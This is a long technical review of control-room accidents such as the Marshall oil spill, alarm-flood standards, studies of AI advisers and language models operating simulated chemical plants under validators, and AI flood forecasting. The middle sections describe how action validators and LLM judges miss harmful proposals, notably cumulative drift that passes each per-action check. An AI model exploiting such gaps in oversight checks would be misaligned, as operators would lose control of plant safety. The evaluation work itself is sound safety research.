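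The diagnosis also made contrary evidence easy to dismiss. Enbridge's procedure described the leak-detection software as unreliable during column separation, so once the analyst had blamed column separation, each new leak alarm seemed to be another symptom of it. The operators were reassured when the first alarm cleared, but it cleared only because the shutdown had stopped the flow. Staff on the next shift said that nobody had told them about the alarm.

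During the first restart, the operator was pumping about 396,000 gallons an hour, but Sarnia had received only 71,062 gallons in total, or about 11 minutes of pumping at that rate. The operator said that either the line had drained or "I'm leaking". Before the second restart, the operator at the Sarnia terminal also said he suspected a leak, but the analyst dismissed the idea. Later that morning a regional manager advised against sending someone to walk the line, reasoning that people would have telephoned if oil had spilled. Residents had been reporting strong smells to the local emergency number since the previous evening, but those calls had not reached Enbridge.

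### The authority to stop pumping

Enbridge already had rules that should have limited the spill. In 1991, staff in the same control centre had mistaken a rupture in Minnesota for column separation and instrument error, and the line had lost 1.7 million gallons. In response, the company required operators to shut down a line if they could not explain abnormal readings within 10 minutes. Other procedures required them to stop at once if three signs of a leak appeared together, and to assume a leak if deliveries differed from the amount pumped by more than 10%. Canada's National Energy Board found that the control room had not followed approved procedures.

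One shift leader used a draft procedure that allowed extra time to refill a drained line, and the NTSB found that staff had become used to exceeding the 10-minute limit. The operators had the authority to stop pumping without fear of punishment. But the analyst effectively took charge, because he offered an explanation and a solution that nobody else felt able to challenge. Under his instructions, the decision to start the line belonged to the operator. He later told investigators that checking the pressures for a leak was also the operator's job, but the operators were relying on him to do it.

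His choice of words also affected whether a restart needed approval. The control room needed permission from a supervisor or regional manager to restart after a "valid" alarm, but not after a "false" one. The shift leader called a supervisor anyway, but the supervisor lacked the technical knowledge to question the analyst and told the shift to try again.

The NTSB recommended that Enbridge train operators, analysts and supervisors together twice a year, and keep its leak detection accurate during startups and shutdowns. It asked the federal pipeline regulator, the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), to require team training across the industry and to extend its qualification rules to everyone who takes part in operating decisions.

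An advisory tool that names a probable cause would take over part of the analyst's role, and operators might defer to it as they would to the analyst. Experiments on automation bias have measured this tendency to defer. At a minimum, the tool should list the evidence against its preferred explanation. It should not be able to cancel a shutdown limit by calling an alarm false. After 10 minutes without a confirmed explanation, pumping should stop, and anyone who wants to restart it should have to show that the line is intact.

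### Alarm standards and pipeline rules

The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA), an industry body based in Britain, first published the best-known guidance on alarm floods, EEMUA 191, in 1999, after the Milford Haven explosion. HSE's information sheet *Better alarm handling* (2000) uses the explosion as an example and refers companies to the guide. In steady operation, the guide classes an average of no more than one alarm every 10 minutes as acceptable for one operator, and more than one a minute as unacceptable. After a major upset, an operator should be able to manage up to 10 alarms in the first 10 minutes, but more than 100 is excessive. The two operators at Milford Haven received alarms at a rate of 250 every 10 minutes, or 125 each.

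The International Society of Automation published a US standard, ISA-18.2, in 2009, four years after Texas City and a year before Marshall, though the dates alone do not show that Texas City influenced it. The standard's targets are similar to EEMUA's, and it treats more than 10 alarms in 10 minutes as a flood. Under the standard, companies should also decide how the operator should respond to each alarm and how urgently, and should not have alarms that require no response.

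Limits on alarm rates address only part of the problem. They would not have fixed the alarm that failed to sound at Texas City. The 11 alarms in the first five minutes at Marshall were technically a flood, but all of them were genuine signs of the rupture, and suppressing some would have removed evidence. Plants also do not always meet published standards. CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* (2025) connects Texas City to a fatal naphtha release in 2022 at the BP-Husky Toledo refinery in Oregon, Ohio. In that accident, operators had more than 3,700 alarms in 12 hours, an average of about 51 every 10 minutes, 23 years after EEMUA published its limits.

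The US rule on pipeline control rooms predates the Marshall accident. NTSB studied pipeline control systems in 2005, and in 2006 Congress ordered PHMSA to adopt several of its recommendations, including reviews of alarms. The resulting rule covers alarm management, shift handovers, controllers' authority and fatigue. NTSB says the fatigue provisions took effect on 30 November 2009, but companies had until August 2011 to write their procedures. The rule's main duties had therefore not yet begun when Enbridge's Line 6B burst.

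The Marshall accident influenced later standards and regulations. In 2015 the American Petroleum Institute published a safety-management standard for pipelines, which the NTSB had requested in its report. In 2017 PHMSA acted on the recommendation about team training by requiring companies to train controllers together with the colleagues who work with them in an emergency. It also required companies to define the roles and qualifications of anyone who can overrule a controller's technical decisions.

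## Advising control-room operators on corrective action

At Marshall, an analyst misdiagnosed the fault and recommended the wrong remedy. Software can now attempt the same work. Some researchers have tested whether people running a simulated plant can use its advice. Others have let the software run a simulated plant without human approval. This is automatic action rather than decision support, but it shows how good the recommendations are when all of them are carried out exactly.

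### An adviser for a formaldehyde plant

Researchers in the Collaborative Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems project built a simulated control room for a plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with 92 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, in four groups. One group had paper procedures and unranked alarms. Another had the same paper procedures and alarms ranked by priority. The other two groups had ranked alarms and could open the procedures on screen, and one of them also had an AI adviser.

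After an hour of training, participants dealt with three faults in order of difficulty. A pressure controller on the methanol tank failed first, then the tank's nitrogen valve, and finally a temperature controller, whose failure set off a flood of alarms.

The adviser uses an influence diagram to identify the fault and choose a procedure. This is a network that links the plant's possible faults, the readings each would produce, the actions open to the operator and the value of each outcome. The project's engineers built it from expert knowledge and the physical equations of the equipment. From the current readings, the software calculates the probability of each fault and then the expected utility of each action:

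EU(*a*) = *P*(*h*₁)*U*(*a*, *h*₁) + … + *P*(*h*ₙ)*U*(*a*, *h*ₙ)

Here *P*(*h*) is the probability of fault *h* given the readings, and *U*(*a*, *h*) is a score for taking action *a* when *h* is the real fault. The software recommends the action with the highest total.

Suppose the pressure in the methanol tank is falling. The readings make it 80% likely that the pressure controller has failed and 20% likely that the nitrogen supply has. Adjusting the nitrogen valve by hand scores 90 out of 100 if the controller is at fault, but only 10 if there is no nitrogen to let in. Switching to the backup supply scores 60 if the controller is at fault and 80 if the nitrogen supply is. The expected utilities are 74 for the valve and 64 for the backup, so the software recommends the valve. If opening the valve produces no flow, the probabilities might change to 30% and 70%. The expected utilities would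 then be 34 and 74, and the software would recommend the backup. The project's diagram is dynamic, meaning it repeats this structure at successive moments and links them, so earlier readings affect the current diagnosis.

The diagram sorts measurements into ranges, so it can recommend only a range for a controller setting. For each fault, a separate program trained by reinforcement learning supplies an exact number. Each program learned by trying settings in the simulator and received a higher reward the closer the readings stayed to their targets. The operator sees the exact number only if it falls within the diagram's range, and otherwise sees the range alone. This comparison is a simple validator, a separate check that accepts or rejects a model's proposal before anyone carries it out.

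Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, later added a hidden Markov model to predict when an operator is about to fail. The model assumes that the sequence of readings, alarms and operator's actions depends on a hidden state, which changes over time with certain probabilities. One of its three hidden states corresponded to failure. It predicted failures during the alarm flood with 95.8% accuracy. The team identified the failure state by comparing the states with the participants' results, so accuracy could be lower with new operators. They suggest using the prediction to alert a supervisor or offer to automate part of the task.

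### Faster responses, similar outcomes

Abbas and colleagues compared the two groups that had on-screen procedures, one with the adviser and one without. They report 47 participants in total but groups of 25 and 23, which add up to 48. On average, participants with the adviser reacted sooner, recovered from faults sooner, kept closer to the prescribed settings and had fewer alarms. They also reported a lower workload. Their overall performance score was higher, but the team graded this by recovery time, so it adds little to the finding about speed.

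The consequences for the plant were nearly the same in both groups. Possible consequences included a shutdown, an overheated reactor and air in the methanol tank, which could form a flammable mixture. The experiment therefore shows that the advice saved time and effort, but not that it prevented accidents.

The adviser's effect on situation awareness, a person's understanding of what is happening and what will happen next, is less clear. The team measured it with questions during each scenario and a questionnaire afterwards. According to the abstract, awareness increased, but in the results the group with the adviser scored lower on both measures. The authors warn that operators could come to rely on the adviser too much. However, participants who accepted more of the AI's suggestions tended to score higher on the questions asked during the scenario.

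The advice was also hardest to use during the alarm flood, when operators most needed help. Participants with the adviser followed the prescribed settings less accurately in that scenario and reported a higher workload. One likely reason is that the reinforcement-learning program controlled the reactor's temperature with constant, abrupt changes. Software can make such changes easily, but they are hard for a person to follow from a screen while handling alarms. The program was rewarded only for keeping readings close to their targets, so its training did not discourage advice that was hard to follow. Abbas and colleagues suggest either automating these adjustments or leaving them to the operator's judgement.

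Amazu and colleagues reported that several participants did not notice the AI adviser's suggestions at first, and some skipped crucial steps. Many preferred the on-screen procedures and turned to the AI only when they were short of time. Others tried to follow both. They sometimes thought the two conflicted, though much of the content was the same, and then stopped using the AI.

Simpler parts of the display also affected performance. The group without ranked alarms reacted more slowly than the others and sometimes followed the wrong procedure. One participant pressed the emergency shutdown button while trying to close a window, because both buttons were blue. In the hardest scenario, a supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm, but none focused on it exclusively. Even correct advice may therefore fail if all the other alarms keep distracting operators.

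### A language model with a fixed list of actions

*Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (Alhazmi, 2026) tested whether general-purpose language models could choose corrective actions without a person. These were reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, and they had no special training for the task. All the tests were run on a simulation of the Tennessee Eastman process, and the study did not compare the models with human operators. Alhazmi, the sole author, works at SABIC, a chemical company.

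The system calls the model when a new alarm sounds and otherwise every two hours. Calls must be at least 15 minutes apart, and there can be no more than 12 in a 48-hour run.

Before each call, ordinary software turns the last four hours of readings into a summary of the plant's state. For each safety limit, it gives the remaining margin and the time until the reading would reach the limit at its current rate. For example, if reactor pressure is 2,850 kilopascals and rising by 50 an hour, it will reach the 3,000 limit in three hours. The summary also lists active alarms, valves that cannot open further and the effects of the model's earlier actions. It flags any instrument readings that don't match the plant's material balance, a comparison that the operators at Texas City lacked.

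The model then returns one of 12 diagnoses and one action from a fixed list. It can change any of nine controller targets or run one of four prepared procedures, such as cutting production by 25%. It can also switch on a protective control scheme that corrects the mix of reactants, or one that cuts production as the plant approaches a limit. Its only other options are to do nothing or to shut the plant down in an orderly way. It cannot move a valve directly. Before choosing, it can try an action in a forward simulation of the plant.

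A validator then runs static checks, which don't require prediction. It confirms that the action is on the list, the new target is within range, the change is not too large, enough time has passed since the last change to that target, and the run has not reached its limit on actions.

For changes to targets or control schemes, the validator also simulates the next six hours with and without the action. It rejects the action if it would cause a shutdown that doing nothing would avoid, or bring a shutdown forward by more than six minutes. It also rejects an action that would breach a minimum safety margin for pressure or temperature by more than doing nothing would. The model can revise a rejected proposal once. An accepted action takes effect three minutes after the call.

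In one run, a change in the mix of reactants set off a pressure alarm after 2.9 hours. The model switched on the scheme that corrects the mix, then cut production and adjusted the level in the reactor. The plant ran for the full 48 hours, whereas it shut down after about six with basic control alone.

### What the language model added

Alhazmi used 13 situations and ran each three times with different measurement noise, for a total of 39 runs. Five situations needed no intervention, and five led to a shutdown under basic control. In the other three, the plant had to change the composition of its product by more than basic control could manage. The table shows how many runs lasted 48 hours within all safety limits:

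| | Runs within limits (of 39) | Correct diagnosis | Rejected by static checks | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic control | 24 | – | – | – |
| Engineered controller | 39 | – | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high effort | 39 | 85% | 3 | $2.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, low effort | 38 | 82% | 10 | $1.31 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37 | 77% | 27 | $0.67 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39 | 74% | 13 | $0.07 |

The engineered controller is basic control with both protective schemes always on. It never let the plant shut down, and neither did a fixed rule table with access to the same summary and actions as the language model. The table's rules were generic, such as cutting production when the pressure is critical and switching on the protective schemes if an alarm persists. The list of actions therefore included an effective remedy, and choosing it did not require much reasoning. This makes the 39 successes stronger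 evidence of the list's quality than of the language model's ability.

The model did better at diagnosis. In the 15 runs that would have ended in a shutdown under basic control, Sonnet 5 at high effort identified the cause every time, while the rule table did so only twice. But the rules are designed to respond to alarms, not to diagnose causes. Alhazmi counted a run as correct if any of the model's diagnoses was right, and the model's final diagnosis was right less often. An operator who saw several diagnoses in turn would have to decide which one to act on.

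The results also depended heavily on what the summary included. In one situation, the plant had to reduce the share of one product from 54% to 40%. The model took no action in any of the three runs, and the product ended up 13.6 percentage points from its target. The summary gave the target and the measurement, but not the difference between them. When Alhazmi added that difference, the model corrected the composition in all three runs.

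Alhazmi did not simulate failed sensors or valves, so no run included misleading readings like those at Milford Haven or Texas City. Every problem in the runs could be solved with the prepared schemes and procedures. The scoring also counted an orderly shutdown as a failure, although the operators at Marshall should have stopped the pumps. No model ordered a shutdown in any run. A test for use in a real plant should include cases where shutting down is the right answer.

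### Acting when no action is needed

Across the four configurations, the models intervened in 42 of the 60 runs in which the plant would have recovered without help. Only one of these interventions led to a shutdown, so most were harmless in the simulator, but they would be a bigger problem as advice to operators. Suppose that 9 in 10 disturbances in a working plant settle by themselves, and that the model always recommends action for the other one. If it also recommended action for 70% of the harmless ones, as in these runs, it would make 73 recommendations for every 100 disturbances, and only 10 of them (14%) would be necessary. Operators could learn to ignore its recommendations, as they learn to discount leak alarms.

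The models' caution also reduces output. In the runs where basic control would have failed, Sonnet 5 at high effort fed the reactor about 19% less of one reactant than the engineered controller did. A plant manager might accept this during an emergency but not after every disturbance.

Three of the 156 runs with a language model ended in a shutdown:

- Sonnet 5 at low effort mistook a change in the mix of reactants for a sticking valve. It switched on the scheme that cuts production instead of the one that corrects the mix. At high effort, the same model made the right diagnosis under identical conditions and kept the plant running.
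- GLM-5.2 treated a disturbance that would have settled by itself as a combination of faults, and its interventions drained a vessel.
- GLM-5.2 diagnosed another disturbance correctly but then changed its diagnosis to a loss of feed that had not happened. Its later corrections overfilled the same vessel.

### Five ways to check a proposal

*OperAItor*, by Vyas and Mercangöz of Imperial College London, focuses on the validator. Its simulated plant turns isopropanol into acetone and has spare pumps and 11 independent safety functions. The test scenarios include failed pumps, a stuck heater, a leak, a pressure sensor that reads too low, and combinations of up to three faults. Without intervention, the plant stops in 18 of the 20 scenarios.

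After PCA detects a fault, the system ranks the likely causes and looks up the relevant equipment. A language model then proposes up to three commands, such as starting a spare pump or changing a controller's target. Every command must exist and be within its permitted range. Vyas and Mercangöz compared five settings for what happens next:

- With no validator, the system carries out the first proposal that meets these basic requirements.
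- With a language-model judge, the same model reviews the proposal in a separate call.
- With a digital twin, the system simulates the next 30 minutes. It looks for a proposal that restores normal operation or at least improves on doing nothing.
- With deterministic checks, fixed rules require the proposal to cite real evidence, identify the hazard, follow the operating procedure and stay within the model's authority.
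- The last setting adds a 30-minute simulation to the deterministic checks.

The model can try up to three more times after a rejection. This table shows the number of scenarios, out of 20, in which the plant stopped:

| Language model | No validator | Judge | Digital twin | Checks | Checks and simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 nano | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
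| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

In the first row, the model could act every five minutes while the fault lasted, whereas in the others it acted once per fault unless a new serious alarm or pump failure occurred. The two procedures also differed in how the system diagnosed faults and explained rejections, so comparing the GPT-5 nano rows does not isolate the effect of repeated decisions. The researchers ran each combination only once per scenario, so a difference of one or two stops could easily be due to chance.

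The effect was clearest for Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model. Deterministic checks reduced its stops from 13 to 7, while the judge increased them to 15. A judge that uses the same model may repeat the mistakes in the original proposal and can also reject proposals that would have helped.

When a single pump failed, Llama did nothing without the checks, but with them it started the spare pump within two and a half minutes. There were four such scenarios, so they could account for four of the six stops avoided. This suggests that the checks probably did not help mainly by blocking dangerous actions. The checks required Llama to give its evidence and planned steps, and it received an explanation of each rejection. This may have guided it to a usable command. The settings with checks also used a language model for planning, which the others may not have done, so the comparison does not show the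 effect of the checks alone.

For the two mid-sized models, the validators made almost no difference. Seven scenarios, four with a loss of cooling in the condenser and three with a leak from a drum, were difficult for nearly every configuration. In a separate analysis, Vyas and Mercangöz found no single permitted action that would have kept the plant within its limits after the loss of cooling. If the list of actions contains no remedy, a validator cannot fix the problem, and the right advice is to call for help or shut down.

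The simulated clock stopped while the models and validators worked, which makes the slower settings look better than they would in practice. One pump failure stopped the plant after about seven minutes. In a separate test, PCA took two minutes to confirm the same fault, which would leave about five minutes to act. On the team's equipment, the digital-twin setting averaged almost six minutes per decision with Qwen3 and almost seven with Mistral. At those speeds, the plant would usually have stopped before the decision arrived.

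### Why the validator mattered in one study and not the other

Alhazmi repeated the 39 runs of Sonnet 5 at high effort without the simulation check, and again without any validator. The plant stayed within its limits every time. Removing the validator did not affect this outcome because, in the original runs, the simulation never led to a rejection and the static checks rejected only three proposals, which were at or slightly beyond a limit. Those three did no harm when they took effect without a validator.

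The model still had to choose from the fixed list and could try out actions in the simulation before proposing them. The test therefore shows that one capable model rarely needed a final check when it had these other safeguards. GLM-5.2 would have been a harder test, since the static checks rejected 27 of its proposals, but Alhazmi did not run it without a validator.

*OperAItor* used smaller models, some of which made poor proposals or none. Its list of permitted actions also included some that made a fault worse. In one run without a validator, GPT-5 nano responded to a leaking drum by lowering the drum's target level, which drained it faster. The plant stopped after about 23 minutes, compared with 46 if the model had done nothing. A range check would not catch this mistake, because the new target was within the permitted range. The digital twin compared the predicted results and selected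 a cut in production instead, which kept enough liquid in the drum until the leak ended.

Extra information about the plant did not reliably prevent such mistakes. Vyas and Mercangöz gave it to GPT-5 nano and the larger GPT-5 mini in six scenarios that had previously gone wrong. In several trials, both models still proposed pumping more liquid out of a drum that was already draining.

The digital twin was an exact copy of the simulated plant, including the current fault, which would not be possible with a real plant. Alhazmi's simulation was more realistic because it had to estimate the disturbance from the readings, so it could wrongly predict that an action was safe. Deterministic checks avoid this problem because they need no model of the process, but they cannot predict what an action will do. In a separate test, Vyas and Mercangöz deliberately submitted proposals that broke the rules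 in 20 cases, and the checks blocked 12.

### How acceptable actions add up to a shutdown

Alhazmi's validator was active in all three runs in which the plant shut down, and it had accepted every action that took effect. It checked each action separately and only six hours ahead, while the trouble built up over a longer period.

Suppose a vessel is half full and the plant shuts down if it empties. A model makes a change that lowers the level by 3 percentage points an hour. The validator simulates the next six hours and accepts the change because the level will still be 32% at the end. When the level reaches 32%, the model makes another change that lowers it by a further 2 points an hour. The validator accepts this change too, because the level will still be 2% after another six hours. Unless something reverses the trend, the vessel empties 24 minutes after that and the plant shuts down.

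Alhazmi's validator was particularly prone to this problem because it set minimum safety margins for pressure and temperature but not for liquid levels, so it would reject a change that affected a level only if it predicted a shutdown. All three shutdowns occurred because the liquid level in the same vessel became too high or too low.

Something similar happened in OperAItor when a hydrogen vent became partly blocked. Without a validator, GPT-5 nano repeatedly reduced production and changed the pressure target. These actions upset the balance between the reactor and the distillation column, and a drum in the column ran low. The plant stopped after about 237 minutes, although the blockage had already cleared.

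Alhazmi proposes that validators examine the whole episode, but has not yet tested this. A simple version could limit the total change to each target over a day, set minimum margins for levels and extend the simulation until the levels stop changing. An operator who approves recommendations one at a time could miss the same gradual drift, so the display should show the combined effect of all changes since the disturbance began.

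## Predicting floods and toxic releases from few measurements

A flood forecaster may have no sensors on the river being forecast, while control-room software has dozens. After an accident at a plant, an emergency agency may know where a toxic or radioactive cloud started but not how much material it contains.

Hydrologists call a river catchment without streamflow measurements an ungauged basin. *AI Increases Global Access to Reliable Flood Forecasts* (Nearing, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) reports that only a few percent of the world's catchments have gauges and that poorer countries tend to have the shortest public records. This is a problem for conventional forecasting models, which engineers adjust to each river until the output matches a long record of past flows. An international association of hydrologists devoted the decade from 2003 to 2012 to ungauged basins and reported little progress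 at the end.

Hunt (2026), in *Ask a Scientist*, reports that Google's first flood forecasting pilot, in India in 2018, relied on real-time river data. Google's forecasts now cover many rivers without gauges and reach 150 countries where more than 2 billion people live.

### Learning from other rivers

The first version of Google's global model learned from 5,680 gauged rivers at once. It uses LSTMs, a type of recurrent network also used in some fault detectors. An LSTM updates an internal memory with each day's weather. With training, this memory can come to represent conditions that nobody has measured directly, such as the amount of snow on the ground.

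The network also receives fixed properties of each catchment, including its area, elevation, soil and land cover, so that one network can make different predictions for different rivers. For example, heavy rain on steep, bare ground reaches the river quickly, whereas deep soil and forest release it over a longer period.

One LSTM reads the past 365 days of weather, averaged over the catchment. It passes its memory to a second LSTM, which reads the weather forecast and predicts the river's average flow for each day up to a week ahead. During training, the program adjusts the network to reduce the difference between predicted and measured flows. The finished model does not need measured flow as an input, so it can run on any river for which there are weather data and maps.

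To estimate how well the model would work where there is no gauge, the researchers divided the gauges at random into ten groups. They trained the model on nine groups, predicted the flow at the gauges in the tenth, and repeated this until they had left out every group once. They also tested it only on years absent from its training data.

A random division is a fairly lenient test, because a river in the test group may have a gauged neighbour with nearly the same weather and soil, unlike rivers in a region with no gauges. The team therefore also ran tests in which they withheld whole climate zones or continents.

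### Results by flood size and region

Nearing and colleagues compared the model with the European Commission's Global Flood Awareness System (GloFAS). GloFAS is a physics-based model that calculates how much rain and melted snow runs off the land, then routes the water through a map of the world's rivers. GloFAS had an advantage in the comparison because its scores included rivers on which engineers had calibrated it.

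The comparison grouped floods by return period. A five-year flood is one that a river reaches or exceeds once every five years on average. The table shows which model had the higher F1 score at each gauge when estimating flow on the current day:

| Return period | Google's model better | Equal | GloFAS better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 64% of gauges | 1% | 35% |
| 2 years | 70% | 3% | 27% |
| 5 years | 60% | 13% | 27% |
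| 10 years | 49% | 27% | 24% |

Google's model also gave earlier warnings. For floods with return periods of one, two and five years, its forecasts five days ahead were about as reliable as GloFAS's same-day estimates, or more reliable. This was the main claim of the version Nature published in 2024, *Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds*.

Both models' scores were low, however. For five-year floods, the average F1 score of Google's model ranged from 0.21 in South America to 0.46 in the South-West Pacific, and that of GloFAS from 0.15 in South America to 0.32 in Europe. If precision and recall are equal, a score of 0.21 means that the model misses about four floods in five and about four in five of its warnings are false. In Asia, the two models did not differ significantly on five-year or ten-year floods.

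Forecasters also have no reliable way to tell which model to use on a particular ungauged river. Nearing and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the better model from the properties of the catchment. Where GloFAS was better, the classifier predicted Google's model 68% of the time.

### What counts as a correct warning

Li, Razavi and colleagues (2026), in *When are AI models ready for deployment?*, argue that even these scores overstate performance because of two choices in Google's evaluation.

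The first concerns the flow that counts as a flood. Suppose a river exceeds 1,000 cubic metres per second once every five years, but the model underestimates its flow and predicts more than 700 only once every five years. One day the model predicts 750, and the river reaches 1,100. Google's evaluation counts a hit, because the prediction and the measurement each crossed their own five-year threshold. Li and colleagues count a miss, because 750 is below the river's measured threshold of 1,000.

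The second is timing. Google's evaluation accepted a warning if the two crossings were within two days of each other, even for estimates of the current day. When Li and colleagues required the same day, the median F1 score for five-year floods fell from about 0.42 to under 0.20. They then applied both changes to larger floods and pooled the results from all the rivers:

| Return period | Recall | Precision |
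|---|---|---|
| 10 years | Under 6% | 7% |
| 50 years | Under 5% | 2% |
| 100 years | Under 6% | 1% |

The first objection is strongest for rivers with gauges, where residents care about the real water level and forecasters can compare predictions with it. On an ungauged river, nobody knows the real threshold, so a forecaster can only report that the predicted flow is unusually high for that model. Google's method tests for such unusually high flows. Li and colleagues reply that a model has to be shown to work where measurements exist before anyone trusts it elsewhere.

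Both rules are extreme in how they treat timing. A two-day error can make a warning useless on a river that rises quickly. But under the same-day rule, if a flood arrives just after midnight instead of just before, the forecast counts as both a miss and a false alarm. A one-day tolerance would be a more sensible test of daily forecasts.

Even a precision of 7% has some value. A ten-year flood begins on about one day in 3,650, so a flood is about 250 times as likely after such a warning as on an average day. By the cost-loss rule, the warning justifies any precaution that costs less than 7% of the loss it would avert. The low recall is more worrying, because if the model misses more than 94% of ten-year floods, residents can conclude almost nothing from the absence of a warning.

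The figures for the largest floods are also uncertain. Only about 260 of the 5,065 rivers had a 100-year flood in their records.

### Google's second version

Google Research's *An improved flood forecasting AI model, trained and evaluated globally* describes a model that is now trained on data from nearly 16,000 gauges, uses an additional weather forecast from Google DeepMind's GraphCast, and has a new network design that handles missing weather data better. *Extending Medium-Range Global Flood Forecasts* (Cohen, Amira and colleagues, 2026) evaluates the updated model.

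The new design, which Gauch and colleagues published in 2025, sends each source of weather data through its own small network. It then averages the outputs for whichever sources are available, so the model can continue if, for example, NASA's satellite rainfall estimates fail to arrive. During training, the program randomly removes inputs so that the model learns to work without them. The design also prevents a fault in the first version, in which passing the memory from one LSTM to the other sometimes made the predicted flow jump for no weather-related reason.

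Cohen and colleagues measured accuracy by the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE):

NSE = 1 − [(*o*₁ − *p*₁)² + … + (*o*ₙ − *p*ₙ)²] / [(*o*₁ − *m*)² + … + (*o*ₙ − *m*)²]

Here *o* is the observed flow on each day, *p* is the predicted flow and *m* is the average observed flow. A perfect forecast scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. The table gives the median over the test rivers. A "gauged" river is one whose past flows were in the training data, although the test years were not:

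| | Gauged, same day | Gauged, 7 days ahead | Ungauged, 7 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second version with GraphCast | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Second version without GraphCast | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.37 |

The first version also scored 0.37 on ungauged rivers seven days ahead, so the new design and nearly three times as many gauges made no difference to that score. The whole improvement came from a better weather forecast. On gauged rivers, the second version's six-day forecast was not significantly worse than the first version's same-day estimate. On ungauged rivers, the gain was only one day.

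Even the comparison on gauged rivers may overstate how much the model improved. In the public review of *Extending Medium-Range Global Flood Forecasts*, the referee Dai Yamazaki pointed out that some rivers may have been ungauged for the first version and gauged for the second. Part of the gain would then come from adding those rivers' own records rather than from a better model.

### Why a better score may not mean better flood warnings

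The NSE covers every day of the year, and most days have no flood. Cohen and colleagues do not report precision or recall, so they leave Li and colleagues' criticism unanswered. They do report that GraphCast makes the predicted flow vary less. Oliver Konold and Karsten Schulz, hydrologists at BOKU University in Vienna, warned in the same public review that this could mean underestimating flood peaks, especially at long lead times.

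The reason is that developers typically train AI weather models to minimise squared error. Suppose that a storm will bring 100 millimetres of rain on either Tuesday or Wednesday, with equal probability. A forecast of 100 millimetres on one of those days is perfect half the time and wrong by 100 on both days the other half, so its total squared error averages 10,000. A forecast of 50 millimetres on each day always has a total squared error of 5,000, so it scores better, but 50 millimetres might not flood the river on either day. LSTMs may also be unable to predict flows far above any in their training data.

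Training on past weather introduces a different error. Archives of weather forecasts go back only to about 2012 or 2016, so for earlier years Google uses a reanalysis, which is a reconstruction of past weather. Cohen and colleagues assume that the reanalysis and the forecasts are similar enough. Konold and Schulz report that their study of 451 catchments found systematic differences that can substantially reduce accuracy. *AIFL* (2026), another global model, addresses this mismatch by training an LSTM on the reanalysis and then adjusting it on real forecasts.

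### Physics-based and hybrid models

In Cohen and colleagues' tests, both versions of Google's model had higher NSE scores than two physics-based systems, GloFAS and GEOGLOWS. Neither of those systems is the strongest possible competitor on a well-measured river. Li and colleagues note that GloFAS provides broad guidance across borders and often supplements local forecasts. A national agency deciding whether to replace its own model would need to compare Google's model directly with it.

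The second version of Google's model improved less on ungauged rivers with large lakes or reservoirs. One likely reason is that dam operators decide when to release water, and the model cannot infer those decisions from the weather. A physics-based model can include each dam's release rule if it is known.

Hybrid models combine the two approaches. For example, a neural network can set the parameters of water-balance equations, which require all rain to evaporate, remain in storage or flow out. This prevents some impossible predictions, but the equations can be wrong. Cohen and colleagues cite several hybrids but tested none, so their results do not show whether a hybrid would do better on ungauged rivers.

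Google is also working on how its model represents geography. Averaging the weather over a whole catchment hides whether a storm is close to the forecast point or hundreds of kilometres upstream. *AI for Global Hydrologic Modeling & Inundation Mapping* (Gauch, 2026) outlines a model that divides the catchment into parts, runs an LSTM on each and uses another network to route the flow downstream, much as a physics-based model does.

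### Flash floods in cities

River gauges are little help in predicting flash floods, which can happen far from any river, typically within six hours of heavy rain. *Protecting cities with AI-driven flash flood forecasting* (Zlydenko and Cohen, 2026) describes the forecasts of urban flash floods that Google began publishing in March 2026, up to 24 hours ahead of the floods. To obtain training examples, Google used its language model Gemini to extract the places and dates of past floods from news reports. Google then trained an LSTM to predict floods from weather data and local properties such as topography, soil and how built-up the area is.

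Each forecast covers a square 20 kilometres across, so a city can use a warning to put its rescue services on standby but not to identify which streets will flood.

For comparison, Zlydenko and Cohen scored the US National Weather Service's flash-flood warnings on the same squares and 24-hour periods. The warnings had a recall of 22% and a precision of 44%. Zlydenko and Cohen report that Google's model achieves similar results in many of the countries that flood most often, but they give its scores only as coloured maps. The Weather Service often issues warnings for smaller areas and shorter periods, so this scoring method may understate how well its warnings perform.

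News reports miss some floods. When the team checked 100 alerts per continent, many apparent false alarms turned out to be real floods, so the model's true precision is higher than measured. Recall is harder to correct. The team measured it on floods in GDACS, an international disaster database, to see how well the model catches the most damaging events, and recall for smaller floods could be quite different. Many African countries had too few recorded events for a reliable estimate. If newspapers seldom report floods in a region, the model could also learn to predict too few floods there.

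### Where a plume goes and how much it contains

For a toxic release, the missing measurement is the source term, which is the amount, composition and timing of the material released. The simplest way to predict where the material goes is the Gaussian plume model, which assumes a steady release and a constant wind:

*C* = *Q*/(2π*uab*) × exp(−*y*²/(2*a*²)) × [exp(−(*z* − *h*)²/(2*b*²)) + exp(−(*z* + *h*)²/(2*b*²))]

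Here *C* is the concentration in the air, *Q* is the release rate, *u* is the wind speed, *h* is the height of the release, *y* is the sideways distance from the plume's centre line and *z* is the height above the ground. The plume's sideways and vertical spread, *a* and *b*, increase with distance downwind and with turbulence. The last term accounts for material that reaches the ground and disperses upwards again.

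For a release at ground level in a wind of 5 metres per second, *a* might be 70 metres and *b* 30 metres at one kilometre downwind. At ground level on the centre line, the formula then reduces to *Q*/(π*uab*), or *Q* divided by about 33,000. A release of 1 gram per second gives 0.03 milligrams per cubic metre, and 1 kilogram per second gives 30 milligrams per cubic metre. The first might be harmless and the second dangerous, but in both cases the concentration 140 metres to the side is 14% of that on the centre line.

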